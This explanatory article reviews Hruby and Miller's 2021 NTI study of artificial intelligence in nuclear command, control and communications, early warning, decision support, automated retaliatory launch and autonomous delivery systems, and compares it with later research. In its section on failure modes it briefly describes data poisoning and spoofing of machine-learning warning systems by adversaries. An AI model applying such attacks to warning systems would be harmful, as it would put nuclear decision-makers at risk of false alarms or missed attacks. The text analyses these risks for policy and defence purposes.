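# Hruby and Miller's 2021 study of artificial intelligence in nuclear-weapon systems

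## What is the study, and how does it judge AI in nuclear weapons?

States with nuclear weapons have used computers since the Cold War to watch for attacks, pass on orders and guide missiles. Artificial intelligence (AI) could take over more of that work. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems*, Jill Hruby and M. Nina Miller (2021) examined where it might do so and judged each use by its benefit, its risk and its likely effect on relations between nuclear-armed rivals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit organisation in Washington that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, published the 44-page paper in August 2021.

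Hruby is a mechanical engineer who spent 34 years at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory whose missions include nuclear weapons, and directed it from 2015 to 2017. She began the paper during a year as NTI's first Sam Nunn Distinguished Fellow, which ended in November 2019, and finished it as a part-time fellow. In July 2021, a month before publication, the Senate confirmed her as Under Secretary for Nuclear Security at the US Department of Energy. In that post she led the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US stockpile of warheads. Miller was an intern at NTI in the summer and autumn of 2019. By the time the paper appeared, she was a doctoral student in security studies and international relations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

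Hruby wrote the paper as a fellow of NTI, a private organisation. It is not a government document, though its timing makes it easy to mistake for a statement of US policy. NTI printed a disclaimer at the front that the views do not necessarily reflect those of its board or of institutions associated with it. The paper presents the judgement of an experienced weapons engineer and a young political scientist, based on public sources, mostly think-tank studies, congressional research reports and the defence press.

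Hruby and Miller start from the premise that AI is coming to nuclear forces. The summary on the cover describes implementation as apparently inevitable, but in the recommendations they call it likely, and only "in the absence of policy decisions to the contrary". The weaker wording suits the paper better, since they go on to ask governments for decisions of that kind.

### What nuclear command and control does

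Most of the paper concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links, people and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and direct nuclear forces. In the United States, satellites first detect the heat of a missile launch. An alert goes to the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado, where analysts check it against ground-based radar and work out where the missile is heading. Specialists call this double check dual phenomenology. Because radar and infrared sensors work on different physical principles, a fault that causes a false reading in one is less likely to do so in the other. If the analysts believe the warning, they pass it to military and political leaders, who confer, weigh their options and, if they decide to respond, send orders to the forces. Hruby and Miller say leaders would have about 15 minutes to decide during an attack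 by intercontinental missiles.

In 2021 the American NC3 system was more than 30 years old and consisted of over 200 separate systems. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 of them, according to an article for the Arms Control Association, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and many networks outside NC3 feed into it or could do so. "AI in NC3" might therefore mean a program that spots intruders on a communications link or one that launches missiles. A single verdict on both would be of little use, which is the best argument for Hruby and Miller's approach.

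AI would be entering a system that is already partly automated. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that early warning relies heavily on automation, as do the rapid retargeting of missiles and the rockets that can transmit launch codes to silos.

### Why surviving forces matter

A state that could destroy all of its rival's nuclear forces in one attack might be tempted to try. The rival, knowing this, might be tempted to fire first. Forces that would survive the attack weaken both temptations, because the attacker could still expect retaliation, called a second strike. Strategic stability is the condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for more arms, and it depends on the ability to launch a second strike.

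Nuclear forces now survive largely by hiding. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, recount that increasingly accurate weapons made missiles in fixed silos vulnerable long ago, so the United States, Russia and China put warheads on submarines and mobile launchers. Software that helped to find those launchers would weaken the second strike even if its owner never meant to use it, because the other side could not be sure of that. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system can be destabilising even if it does not work, merely because a rival believes in it, and Hruby and Miller repeat the point when they discuss missile defence. Countries other than the intended target may also feel threatened. The United States may want to track the mobile missiles of a minor nuclear power, while Russia and China fear that the same technology will mature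 into a threat to their own.

"Stability" covers several conditions that can conflict. Geist and Lohn use "first-strike stability" to mean that no state can launch a surprise attack without fearing devastating retaliation. Crisis stability means keeping a confrontation from escalating, and arms-race stability means the absence of military inequalities that one side could exploit. Overwhelming automatic retaliation is ideal for deterring a surprise attack, but Geist and Lohn call it "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis, when leaders are manoeuvring forces to send signals and mistakes are more likely. Hruby and Miller mention crisis and arms-race instability in places, but they don't define "strategic stability". Readers often have to infer which kind they mean.

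### Rules, learning and human supervision

Hruby and Miller use "artificial intelligence" to mean computation that performs functions people usually perform, and they mainly distinguish between two ways of building it. In rules-based AI, such as aircraft autopilots and the control systems of nuclear power plants, people write the behaviour as if-then instructions. Such a program is consistent and does not tire, but somebody must write every rule, and the program can fail in a situation that no rule covers.

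Machine learning replaces handwritten rules with patterns that an algorithm finds in a large set of examples. The algorithm applies those patterns to new cases, so its results are probabilistic. A rules-based warning program might raise an alarm whenever an infrared reading stayed above a set level for a set time. A machine-learning program would compare the reading with many recorded and simulated launches and estimate how well it matched. Machine learning can handle relationships that nobody knows how to write down, but it has weaknesses that matter a good deal in a nuclear setting.

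Hruby and Miller cite Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green for the view that a nuclear force would probably use rules-based AI rather than machine learning, because failure would have such grave consequences. Horowitz and colleagues made a slightly different argument. They judged machine learning still too immature in 2019 to run high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations without human control, and thought cautious bureaucracies unlikely to be the first to adopt it, whereas rules-based systems had been used in nuclear operations for decades. Hruby and Miller consider both approaches, and some of the uses they imagine, such as predicting the path of a manoeuvring missile from simulated flights, plainly call for machine learning.

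Hruby and Miller devote two sentences to artificial general intelligence, which would adapt to new contexts as people do. They reported a wide belief that it was "a decade or two away from maturity", based on a 2020 *Forbes* article. They do not discuss large language models, the systems trained on vast amounts of text that now power chatbots and software agents. This omission is the most visible sign of the paper's age. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a debate about nuclear risk that focuses particularly on language models and on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, an August commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, urged the US Department of War to use language models to understand how conflicts escalate. Leaving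 general intelligence aside is less unusual, as Horowitz does the same five years later, preferring to study algorithms built for a specific task.

Three terms describe the human role in an automated system. A human in the loop makes the final decision, a human on the loop supervises a system that acts by itself, and a system with the human out of the loop is fully autonomous. In a warning centre, for example, an officer in the loop must approve an alert before leaders receive it, while an officer on the loop can halt an alert that the software is already sending. If the officer is out of the loop, nobody checks the alert. These terms describe formal authority and do not cover whether the officer has the time, information or confidence to overrule the machine. Hruby and Miller regard people and machines working together as more reliable than a machine alone, but they do not expect people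 to catch every error.

### The earlier literature

Several groups had already studied much of this subject by 2021. Geist and Lohn wrote for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, after three workshops in May and June 2017, each with 15 to 19 nuclear specialists and AI researchers. The participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could severely damage strategic stability by 2040, but they disagreed about how and why, even within the same profession. Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions into camps: "Complacents", who thought the dangerous tasks were too hard for AI; "Alarmists", who wanted AI kept out of nuclear war; and "Subversionists", who focused on how an adversary might trick it.

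Horowitz and colleagues argued that a state confident that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has little reason to risk automation, while one that fears losing its forces or communications may find the risk attractive. Hruby and Miller draw on this reasoning when they ask why any government would want automated retaliatory launch, a system that would carry out a nuclear counterstrike with little or no human decision at the time.

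The broadest survey came from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The project's first publication, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), edited by Vincent Boulanin, covered Euro-Atlantic views and began a planned regional trilogy. The final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), followed two years of research and workshops in cities from Stockholm to Seoul, and examined the military plans of eight nuclear-armed states. It forecast "slow and steady" adoption, but said AI could affect stability before any state deployed it, because a state may react to what it thinks a rival's investment will produce.

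A few months before the NTI paper, Jessica Cox and Heather Williams published *The Unavoidable Technology: How Artificial Intelligence Can Strengthen Nuclear Stability* (2021) in *The Washington Quarterly*. Hruby and Miller discuss two of Cox and Williams's proposals, one on autonomous weapons that nobody could recall in a crisis and one on regular talks among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

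Hruby and Miller say they want to deepen this discussion by giving more detail on particular uses. Their study has less theory than the work of Horowitz and colleagues and far less material on individual countries than SIPRI's, but it divides the subject into uses specific enough for a government to accept one and refuse another.

### How the authors reach their judgements

Hruby and Miller divide the subject into two areas: nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and autonomous nuclear-weapon systems. Within NC3, they cover reliable communication, early warning, decision support (tools that assemble a picture of events or propose responses but leave decisions to people) and automated retaliatory launch. For each use, they describe what is publicly known about existing systems, imagine what AI might add, and reason about the benefits, risks and consequences for stability.

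Hruby and Miller deal only briefly with war-gaming, the physical protection of weapons and materials, the monitoring of arms-control agreements, and missile defence. Their reason is that these subjects have less impact on strategic stability. This is hard to accept for missile defence, because a few paragraphs later they call it a significant driver of new offensive nuclear weapons and warn that even the perception of research on AI for missile defence could be destabilising.

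Most of the uses Hruby and Miller describe are, in their word, "hypothesized" from knowledge of AI and of nuclear systems, because there was little public information to draw on. They found little about AI in Russian or Chinese nuclear forces, and the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center listed no nuclear work among its published priorities. They observed that nuclear uses seemed to be advancing more slowly than other military ones, "or perhaps more covertly".

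Hruby and Miller summarise their conclusions in a chart that plots benefit against risk. Its five boxes are coloured from green for the uses most likely to stabilise, through yellow and orange, to red for those most likely to destabilise. Neither axis has a scale. Hruby and Miller ran no experiment, estimated no probabilities, and give no rule that another analyst could use to place a sixth box or dispute the position of the first five. Early warning has a single box, even though they discuss today's sensors and future sensor networks very differently in the text.

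Hruby and Miller also use "risk" in two senses. They rank automated launch as the riskiest use in NC3 because a failure could cause a nuclear attack. They consider fully autonomous weapons, which could choose their own route or target and which they say did not exist in 2021, highly risky mainly because the technology is immature. Engineers would normally separate the probability of a failure from its consequences, since better testing reduces only the probability. A later article in War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, proposes a stricter approach that draws on the regulation of civil nuclear power. Its approach is to estimate how likely an accidental launch is with a given combination of AI and other subsystems, and keep that likelihood below a set threshold.

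Probably no one could have produced such a number in 2021, because real attacks and real failures of warning systems are too rare to supply the data. But Hruby and Miller could have written the missing scoring rule without any data.

Hruby and Miller may also overestimate how far the boxes on the chart can move. They treat technical risk largely as something that research and testing can reduce, so a use that looks dangerous now may become acceptable. In a later study of costs and benefits, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin (2025) holds that some of the risks are inherent in machine learning. If Lin is right, waiting for the technology to mature will help less than the chart implies.

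The paper covers a near term of 0–5 years and a mid term of 5–10 years. Counted from publication, the first period ended in August 2026 and the second ends in August 2031. Hruby and Miller did not systematically assign uses of AI to one period or the other, and only occasionally remark that a capability will take longer, so the end of the first period does not settle many of their forecasts. The public record does not settle them either. In spring 2026, Horowitz wrote that the integration of AI into the nuclear domain was still at too early a stage to assess its effect on stability empirically.

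## Where could AI be used, and which uses does the study accept?

Hruby and Miller accept AI most readily for keeping communications working, and they reject it for launching nuclear weapons or choosing their targets. Their views on early warning and decision support fall in between and depend heavily on what else a government builds.

### Reliable communication

Warnings, conferences between leaders and launch orders all travel over communication links, so their failure would affect the rest of NC3. AI could help defend those links against cyberattack. Other networks have used automated defences of this kind since at least 2005, in spam filters, antivirus programs and intrusion detectors. In NC3, such software could run several detection algorithms at once and look for patterns of behaviour that point to a particular attacker. Hruby and Miller think it may be necessary once digital equipment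 replaces the old hardware, although it would not catch every attack.

AI could also reroute messages around damage. The United States now relies on redundant paths through space, through the air and over land. A program that monitored all of them could pick the best path at any moment and set up new ones as links failed. Hruby and Miller expect this to calm a crisis, because leaders would have less reason to escalate if the network recovered quickly. Nuclear and conventional forces share some communications, so a conventional strike might damage nuclear links by accident. Both American and Russian doctrine in 2021 allowed a nuclear response to attacks on critical infrastructure.

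Hruby and Miller judge this use the most beneficial and least risky of the five, provided that armed forces first learn from AI in less dangerous systems. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study of NC3 modernisation for the Federation of American Scientists, is warier about rerouting. He warns that the software could accidentally bypass a key decision-maker, which he rates a medium risk because authority would then pass in practice to whoever was still connected. Hruby and Miller do not discuss this possibility. It could happen without a hacker or a faulty program, because the quickest route for a message may miss someone who ought to see it.

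### Early warning

The main argument for using AI in early warning is that it could give leaders more time to decide. A missile's flight time is fixed, so any time saved in analysis adds to the roughly 15 minutes they have. Software could process data at the satellite and radar stations before it reached the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), then combine the satellite and radar data with other intelligence, a step called sensor fusion. With more satellites, the software might predict a missile's path before ground radar could detect the missile.

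Hruby and Miller also describe a bolder way to save time. If satellites had already observed preparations at a launch site, the system could alert leaders as soon as an infrared sensor detected the launch, so they could confer while waiting for confirmation. This would give them the most time, but they would start weighing a nuclear response before radar had checked the warning, and dual phenomenology is meant to prevent decisions based on unchecked warnings.

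Hruby and Miller do not estimate how many minutes AI would save. They concede that faster warning is not necessarily the best way to gain time, and cite in an endnote a 2019 study for the Institute for Defense Analyses. In that study, Chambers and colleagues concluded that faster warning would probably cost more and achieve less than other measures, including preparing senior advisers better, making nuclear forces more survivable, and improving intelligence before an attack and damage assessment after one. This finding deserved a place in the main text, because a president whose forces can survive an attack does not have to decide within 15 minutes. Hays likewise puts resilience and redundancy ahead of speed.

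Accuracy is a better argument for AI here. Hruby and Miller suggest that a well-trained system might distinguish a nuclear missile from a conventional one, a decoy or an unexpected natural event, and they call this perhaps the most stabilising contribution of AI with advanced sensors. But the system would have to learn from little real data, and people might struggle to notice its mistakes in time.

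Tracking matters most for hypersonic glide vehicles. They travel as fast as ballistic missiles but fly lower, so ground radar detects them later, and they manoeuvre, so their targets are hard to predict. An AI system trained on simulated flights could match sensor data to possible paths and likely targets. Its predictions would improve during the flight, but there would be less time left to act on them.

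The same advances could reveal mobile missiles before launch. That would give the observing state more notice of an attack, but it would also threaten the forces some rivals depend on for a second strike. Hruby and Miller think using AI with today's satellites and radars is likely to be stabilising if governments manage the risks. They urge caution with larger sensor networks, and warn that a network able both to track missiles in flight and to find mobile launchers could be seriously destabilising.

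Some of this work had begun by 2021. Hruby and Miller cite reports that NORAD was developing an AI system called Pathfinder. The system combines data from more than 300 sensors to help operators assess threats faster, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The primer's source is a March 2021 news article that Hruby and Miller also cite, so the figure is not evidence of progress since then.

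Official language about the human role has changed more visibly. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress that people should be on the loop rather than in it for missile detection, because machines are faster. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, was stricter in its 2025 statement to Congress (reproduced by Mishra and Reiner), promising to keep a person in the loop for every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions on starting or ending nuclear use. Read literally, the word "informing" means the promise covers warning as well as launch. The operator has a weaker role in Russia's procedure, as Hruby and Miller described it in 2021. The system automatically alerts leaders, and the duty officer can argue through a separate channel that they should disregard the alert.

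### Decision support

After a warning, leaders need to understand the wider situation and compare responses. AI could help them understand the situation by searching drone video, intelligence reports and other data for patterns that people would miss or find too late. Hruby and Miller give the example of a system that established that no massive attack was under way, even as panic spread on social media. Such knowledge could relieve the pressure to use nuclear weapons.

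The benefit for response options is less certain. Computers can already calculate the blast and radiation from a strike without AI, allowing for weather and population. AI might add an estimate of how a conflict would unfold, perhaps by training against itself through several rounds of action and reaction. Hruby and Miller say this depends on whether such training is possible and gives reliable results. Success in a game with fixed rules would not establish that, since nobody can check a simulated nuclear crisis against a record of real ones.

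AI may also influence nuclear decisions without being part of NC3. In 2020 General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that NC3 would operate within significant parts of the new command network for conventional forces, which observers expected to use AI. An error in the conventional network could therefore reach nuclear commanders. Russia and China were also pursuing decision aids. Russia had run a national command centre for both nuclear and conventional action since 2014 and had announced that an upgrade would add AI.

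Hruby and Miller conclude that careful use of AI for situational awareness could solve the fast-growing shortage of time to process all the available information. They want checks on data that passes between systems, and training against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it contradicts one's own evidence or expertise. They list decision support and cybersecurity among the uses that wealthy nuclear states seem most likely to adopt.

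### Automated retaliatory launch

The best-known precedent for automated launch is Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand in the West, which the Soviet Union deployed in 1986. Once active, the system monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If it found none and nobody deactivated the system within a set period, it transferred launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker. They could then fire rockets that would transmit launch codes to missile silos.

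Hruby and Miller call Perimeter the only known automated system for nuclear retaliation. "Automated" is a loose description, because the system was a way to delegate authority, and by most accounts a person still had to order the launch. By 2021 Perimeter was reportedly the backup to Russia's main command system, Kazbek, and some unconfirmed media reports said that it used AI.

A state might want automated launch for three reasons. Its leader could die or lose contact before ordering retaliation, as the Soviet Union feared. Its forces might be so few or so exposed that it had to launch them before they were destroyed. Or its government might believe that war had become too fast for people to make launch decisions in time.

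In a 2019 article, "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'", military educators Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an AI system with predetermined responses that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" faster than people could. They wanted this speed because weapons such as hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles shorten the time between warning and impact.

James Winnefeld, a retired US admiral, proposed an alternative the same year called "decide under attack". With missiles apparently in flight, the president would decide what should happen if nuclear explosions followed and the president died. Nobody would carry out the order until several explosions had been confirmed and some hours had passed. The order would still stand if the president died, and a false alarm would not lead anyone to carry it out because no explosions would follow. But the plan suits only a state whose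 forces and communications could survive those hours, so a government with a few vulnerable missiles would gain little from it.

Hruby and Miller acknowledge that automated launch might deter an attack by making retaliation certain, but they reject it because an error could itself start a nuclear war. They also see little reason to fight such a war at machine speed when the weapons exist mainly to deter. They do not consider keeping a person in the loop a sufficient safeguard, because the operator might trust a faulty recommendation from a system trained on simulated data. They object to AI that would choose targets just before launch because it would optimise the attack without requiring anyone to consider its consequences.

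### Automated threats as coercion

All three reasons assume that a state wants to retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (War on the Rocks, August 2026) that a state might also automate its weapons to frighten others into giving way. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader could make the threat more believable by handing the decision to a computer and giving up the chance to back out, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel.

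The article draws on three survey experiments, which Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe in full in *Out of the Loop*. Participants in Britain read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had vaguely warned NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft there. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version of the threat, Vladimir Putin kept the final decision, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's action.

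The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants, about 400 for each form of the threat. Those who read about the automated system put the chance of Russian nuclear use more than 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. More of them also strongly opposed defying the threat (20 per cent against 10.9 per cent). The second experiment, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and was a harder test because the researchers removed the sentences stating whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. In the third, in October 2024, 117 members of Parliament read both forms in random order.

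In the 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz report that automation made the public over 13 points more likely to believe that Russia would launch, and members of Parliament nine points more likely to support backing down. The politicians did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, which made some of them more cautious. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the fact and rests on a small sample.

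The experiments also made the threat easier to believe than it would be in reality. Participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would have trouble proving this without exposing its software, and would have an incentive to bluff. Survey answers are also a weak guide to what a cabinet would do in a war.

Even so, the results show a gap in Hruby and Miller's argument. They treat the danger of losing control as a reason to refuse automation, but for a state that wants to coerce others, that danger makes the threat effective. Evidence that the system might fail would not necessarily deter such a state. The case against building such a system still holds, and Schwartz and Horowitz themselves advise NATO countries not to, but it may not persuade rivals.

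### Autonomous delivery systems

A fully autonomous nuclear-weapon system, as Hruby and Miller define it, could do things such as change its route, avoid interceptors, identify a target, loiter or return home without human engagement. Bombers and submarines do not meet this definition because they have crews. A ballistic missile has no contact with people after launch and may correct its flight, but it does not qualify either, because people have chosen its target and course in advance.

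Autonomy could help a weapon evade missile defences on a long route, which might make its owner more confident in its ability to launch a second strike. Weapons that locate targets more precisely might also allow smaller arsenals. Hruby and Miller think that unpredictability tends to cancel these gains, because an opponent who cannot tell where a weapon is going might assume the worst. For this reason, and because the technology is still immature, they favour a ban on full autonomy.

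The systems they examined in 2021 fell short of that threshold or were too secret to classify:

- **Poseidon** is a Russian nuclear-powered underwater vehicle. Its very large warhead suggested a preset detonation point rather than a search for targets, so Hruby and Miller judged it probably semi-autonomous.
- **Burevestnik** is a Russian nuclear-powered cruise missile, which Russia said could stay aloft for days. It might loiter or change course, but they found no public detail about its autonomy.
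- **The B-21** is an American bomber designed to fly with or without a crew. The plan allowed uncrewed flight only on non-nuclear missions.
- **The DF-ZF** is a Chinese hypersonic glide vehicle. Hruby and Miller write in the main text that China had not confirmed a nuclear role or any autonomy for it, but in an endnote they say China had declared it capable of carrying both nuclear and conventional warheads.

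Russia has continued both of its projects. Schwartz and Horowitz listed nuclear-powered cruise missiles and underwater drones among the weapons it was still developing in August 2026. There are signs that Burevestnik is moving towards service. *Busting the Burevestnik*, a 2024 podcast episode with Lewis and Eveleth, discussed satellite images of a probable deployment site near a nuclear storage facility, about 300 miles north of Moscow. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its "flying Chornobyl" Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reported that both of Russia's Il-976 aircraft, which track missiles and record test data, had reached the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya by late August. However, we cannot tell from a launch site or tracking aircraft whether the missile can choose its own route. In January 2026, Hays still named only the B-2 and B-52H as American nuclear-capable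 bombers.

### The chart and the public record

On a chart of benefit against risk, Hruby and Miller place reliable communication at the end with the most benefit and the least risk. They place automated launch and fully autonomous systems at the risky and destabilising end, though full autonomy would bring some operational benefit. Decision support and early warning lie in between.

Hruby and Miller assess decision support inconsistently. In the executive summary they group it with communication as "relatively low risk" and likely to be stabilising, but beside the chart they group it with early warning and say that the risks and effects on stability of both need close consideration. They also ask for more research in the summary, which narrows the difference, but an official who read only the summary would get a more favourable view of decision support.

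Hays avoids the problem by rating particular procedures rather than whole categories. He considers it low risk to use AI to monitor equipment, schedule maintenance or train operators. Software that sorts information for a command centre is medium risk because it may bias what leaders see. Crisis advice is high risk when people under time pressure treat it as authoritative, and automated threat assessment is high risk when the model is opaque and leaves people less time to decide. Decision support therefore ranges from low to high risk, depending on how people use it. These separate ratings are more useful to a government than one rating for the whole category, although Hays calls them illustrative and, like Hruby and Miller, has no measurements to support them.

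Public evidence about present use best fits the low end of that scale. Mishra and Reiner report that AI tools in NC3 are narrow and play supporting roles, such as monitoring, translation and predictive maintenance. In their primer, though, they often fail to separate existing uses from possible ones. For instance, they write that language-processing systems "could be and often are" applied to communications, without identifying one in service. Hays found that US Strategic Command had begun to explore how AI could speed up human decisions, but that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to use it at critical decision points in NC3.

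## How could AI in nuclear systems fail or make war more likely?

AI could make nuclear war more likely by failing, or by working well enough to frighten a rival. These dangers need different remedies because better testing makes failure less likely, but a reliable tracking system is more alarming to the country whose missiles it can find.

### Learning from events that have rarely happened

Machine-learning systems need many examples to learn from, and there are few for nuclear warning. Engineers have data on the heat of ballistic missile launches and can fill gaps for newer missiles by modelling how the rockets burn. They have much less data on hypersonic flights and very little on failures of warning systems. Hruby and Miller fear "brittle failure", in which a program that has worked well suddenly breaks down in a situation outside its rules or training. For a warning system, that situation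 might be the first real attack or an accident that resembles one.

Simulated data can help train AI for nuclear systems, but it can include only the errors and attacks that the simulation's designers have thought of. Secrecy also makes flaws in the AI slower to correct. Commercial machine learning improved quickly partly because researchers shared data and code, whereas a nuclear system would learn from classified data that few outsiders could inspect.

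### False data and hidden reasoning

An adversary can also supply bad data on purpose. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples a system learns from, and the damage often stays hidden until the system makes a mistake. In spoofing, the attacker manipulates the input instead, for example by altering an image so slightly that a person sees no change but the software misclassifies it.

Either method could hide a real missile launch or create a false one. Hruby and Miller describe a third party that sends fake signals or images of an incoming missile attack as a diversion. The country receiving them would probably suspect a nuclear-armed rival first, and might have only minutes to discover its mistake. AI that defends a network against such intrusions is also a new target for attackers. False GPS coordinates can already divert drones, and could similarly misdirect autonomous weapons.

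Tampering is harder to find when nobody can follow how the software reaches its results. Engineers can list every numerical setting in a neural network and still be unable to explain why it classed a signal as a missile. Officers can question a radar report by asking which station detected the object and where it was heading, but they have little to ask about when a neural network gives them only a probability.

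Designers may also build their own mistaken assumptions about an adversary into an AI system. Hruby and Miller compare this with an Amazon hiring tool that rejected women because most of the company's earlier recruits were men. If designers of a nuclear system assumed that a rival moves its mobile missiles only before an attack, the system would treat a routine exercise as preparation for war. Simulated data based on the same assumption would not reveal the error.

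### Too much trust and too little

Human supervisors can catch such errors only if they know when to doubt the machine. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported an American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged this a false alarm and reported a malfunction. Horowitz worries that a future officer might defer to a more impressive AI system, or that a military confident in its software might not keep such an officer on duty.

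Distrust of automated systems can be just as deadly. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin recount in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

Experts disagree about whether people first trust a machine too much or too little. Hruby and Miller cite research in which people distrust a machine at first and later trust it too much. Horowitz expects overconfidence early, while a technology is fashionable, and a "trust gap" later, when it has become better than its reputation. A review of automation research, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, gives some support to the first view. It found that people made more errors by over-trusting aids that were consistently very accurate than aids whose accuracy varied. Operators may therefore be least prepared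 for a failure in a warning system that almost never fails.

Kahn and colleagues also tested whether military training helps. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified aircraft as friendly or hostile within 7 or 10 seconds, received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022. The cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the civilians. They were also nearly twice as likely to change them when told that the adviser had been extensively tested than when told that it was still in testing (8.5 per cent against 4.6 per cent), which is how a well-calibrated user should behave.

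Training may not explain the first difference. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, so the cadets had less reason to change their minds. Identifying pictures of aircraft is also very different from deciding whether a nuclear attack has begun.

### When two warnings count as one

Dual phenomenology protects against many false alarms, but only if the two sensors fail for different reasons. A hypothetical example, not taken from the NTI paper, shows how much this protection depends on that condition.

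Suppose 1 in every 10 million events that a warning system assesses is a real attack. Its sensor detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm for 1 in 10,000 harmless events. Over 10 million events, the sensor will raise about 1,000 false alarms and almost certainly detect the one real attack. The chance that any given alarm signals a real attack is therefore only about 0.1 per cent.

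A second sensor of the same quality, with independent errors, would confirm only 1 in 10,000 of those false alarms but would nearly always confirm the real attack. If *p* is the share of events that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that a double alarm is real is *pd*² / (*pd*² + (1 − *p*)*f*²), or about 91 per cent. If the sensors always make the same errors, the second alarm adds no information, so *d* and *f* are no longer squared and the chance stays near 0.1 per cent.

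| Source of the alarm | False alarms per 10 million events | Chance that the attack is real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Two sensors with independent errors | 0.1 | 91% |
| Two sensors, the second repeating 1% of the first's false alarms | 10 | 9% |
| Two sensors with identical errors | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The third row is the most worrying because even a small overlap removes most of the protection. AI could create such an overlap without changing the sensors. If one model interprets both the infrared and the radar data, a flaw in that model can produce both confirmations. Two separate models could also share a flaw if they learned from the same simulated launches. Leaders would hear that two physically different sensors agreed, and might feel 91 per cent sure when the evidence justified far less confidence.

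The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If 1 in 10,000 assessed events were a real attack, as someone might believe in a severe crisis, a single alarm would mean a 50 per cent chance that an attack was under way. No one has the data to establish that starting figure, so a system that reports a precise probability of attack must rely on somebody's guess.

A single source can produce false data that looks like reports from many sensors. This happened in November 1979, when someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational computer in the US nuclear command system. Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI combining all the sensor data would "almost certainly" have judged the attack on the tape to be real, because a realistic tape reproduces everything the sensors would report. Recognising the error required information from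 outside the sensor data.

Lin's conclusion depends on where the AI gets its data. Software that received only the tape's output would find consistent evidence of an attack, but software with its own direct links to the radars and satellites would find no attack and could report the mismatch. The incident therefore supports having a separate channel of information more strongly than it supports keeping AI out of warning altogether.

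Hruby and Miller report two ways that Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, might fail, both suggested by the risk researcher Anthony Barrett. It might mistake a meteorite strike for American nuclear explosions, or it might launch because a terrorist attack had cut its communications. Since Perimeter checks for both explosions and a lost link to the leadership, neither event alone should trigger a launch. But a large meteorite strike near the capital could produce both signs.

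### Errors from outside nuclear command

An error in a conventional battlefield tool could pass into NC3. Hruby and Miller add that software might misjudge whether events are connected. For example, it might mistake a satellite fault and an unrelated cyberattack for the start of a single campaign.

John Shanahan, a retired US general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, takes this argument further in a September 2025 Arms Control Association article. He points to software that identifies objects in drone video and to language models that help staff frame a problem. Their output may enter an intelligence assessment, then a briefing, then a set of options for the president, without anyone along the way knowing that AI contributed. Small errors could grow as one model's output becomes another's input. AI agents, which act across networks with little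 supervision, would make such chains harder to predict.

Shanahan thinks language models are a more immediate danger than their distance from nuclear weapons suggests. He gives no case in which an error has travelled this whole route, and says that no current simulation can capture the full system in a real crisis, so his argument rests on a plausible mechanism. But it fits the public evidence about adoption. He found no sign that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3, but thought its use in neighbouring systems was almost certain.

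### Language models in simulated crises

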